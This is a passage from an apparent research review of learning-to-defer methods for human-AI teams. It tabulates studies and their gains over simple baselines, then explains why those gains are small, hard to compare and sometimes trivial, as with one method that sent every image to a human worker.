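| Mozannar and colleagues (2023) | Replayed answers, nine tasks | Better simple rule | −0.7 to +0.8 | 5 splits, no interval |
| Palomba and colleagues (2024) | Replayed answers, four tasks | Better simple rule | −0.3 to +0.2 | 1 split, no interval for the lead |
| Bary and colleagues (2025) | Generated and synthetic answers | Conformal rule | −0.6 to +0.4 | 5 seeds, standard deviations |
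| Montreuil and colleagues (2026) | Mostly generated answers | One-vs-all surrogate | +0.1 | 5 draws of workers |
| Mou and colleagues (2026) | Replayed answers, three people | Rejector that ignores time | +0.8 to +3.8 | Tests, significant for two people |
| Inkpen and colleagues (2022) | 58 live players | Assistants with other kinds of mistakes | +3 | p = 0.55 |
| Mahmood and colleagues (2024) | 130 live workers | Standard model | +7 | Tests, one network per method |

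Leads over simple rules are about 5 or 6 points when researchers design a simulated human so that a team can specialize, and within a point of zero when they replay people's recorded answers. Gao and colleagues found a larger lead, but the rejector in their two-stage team hardly worked. The largest lead with real people is the 7-point gain in the dog experiment, which used images chosen to separate what people do well from what models do well.

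Averaging these numbers would be misleading. The studies use different units and comparisons, and some compare only ways of dividing up cases. Five of the twelve also use the same dataset, CIFAR-10H, so their results aren't independent.

A lead can also be statistically clear without coming from training. On CIFAR-10H, a learned method beat Bary and colleagues' conformal rule by about three standard errors or more with each of the three networks, but it sent every image to a worker.
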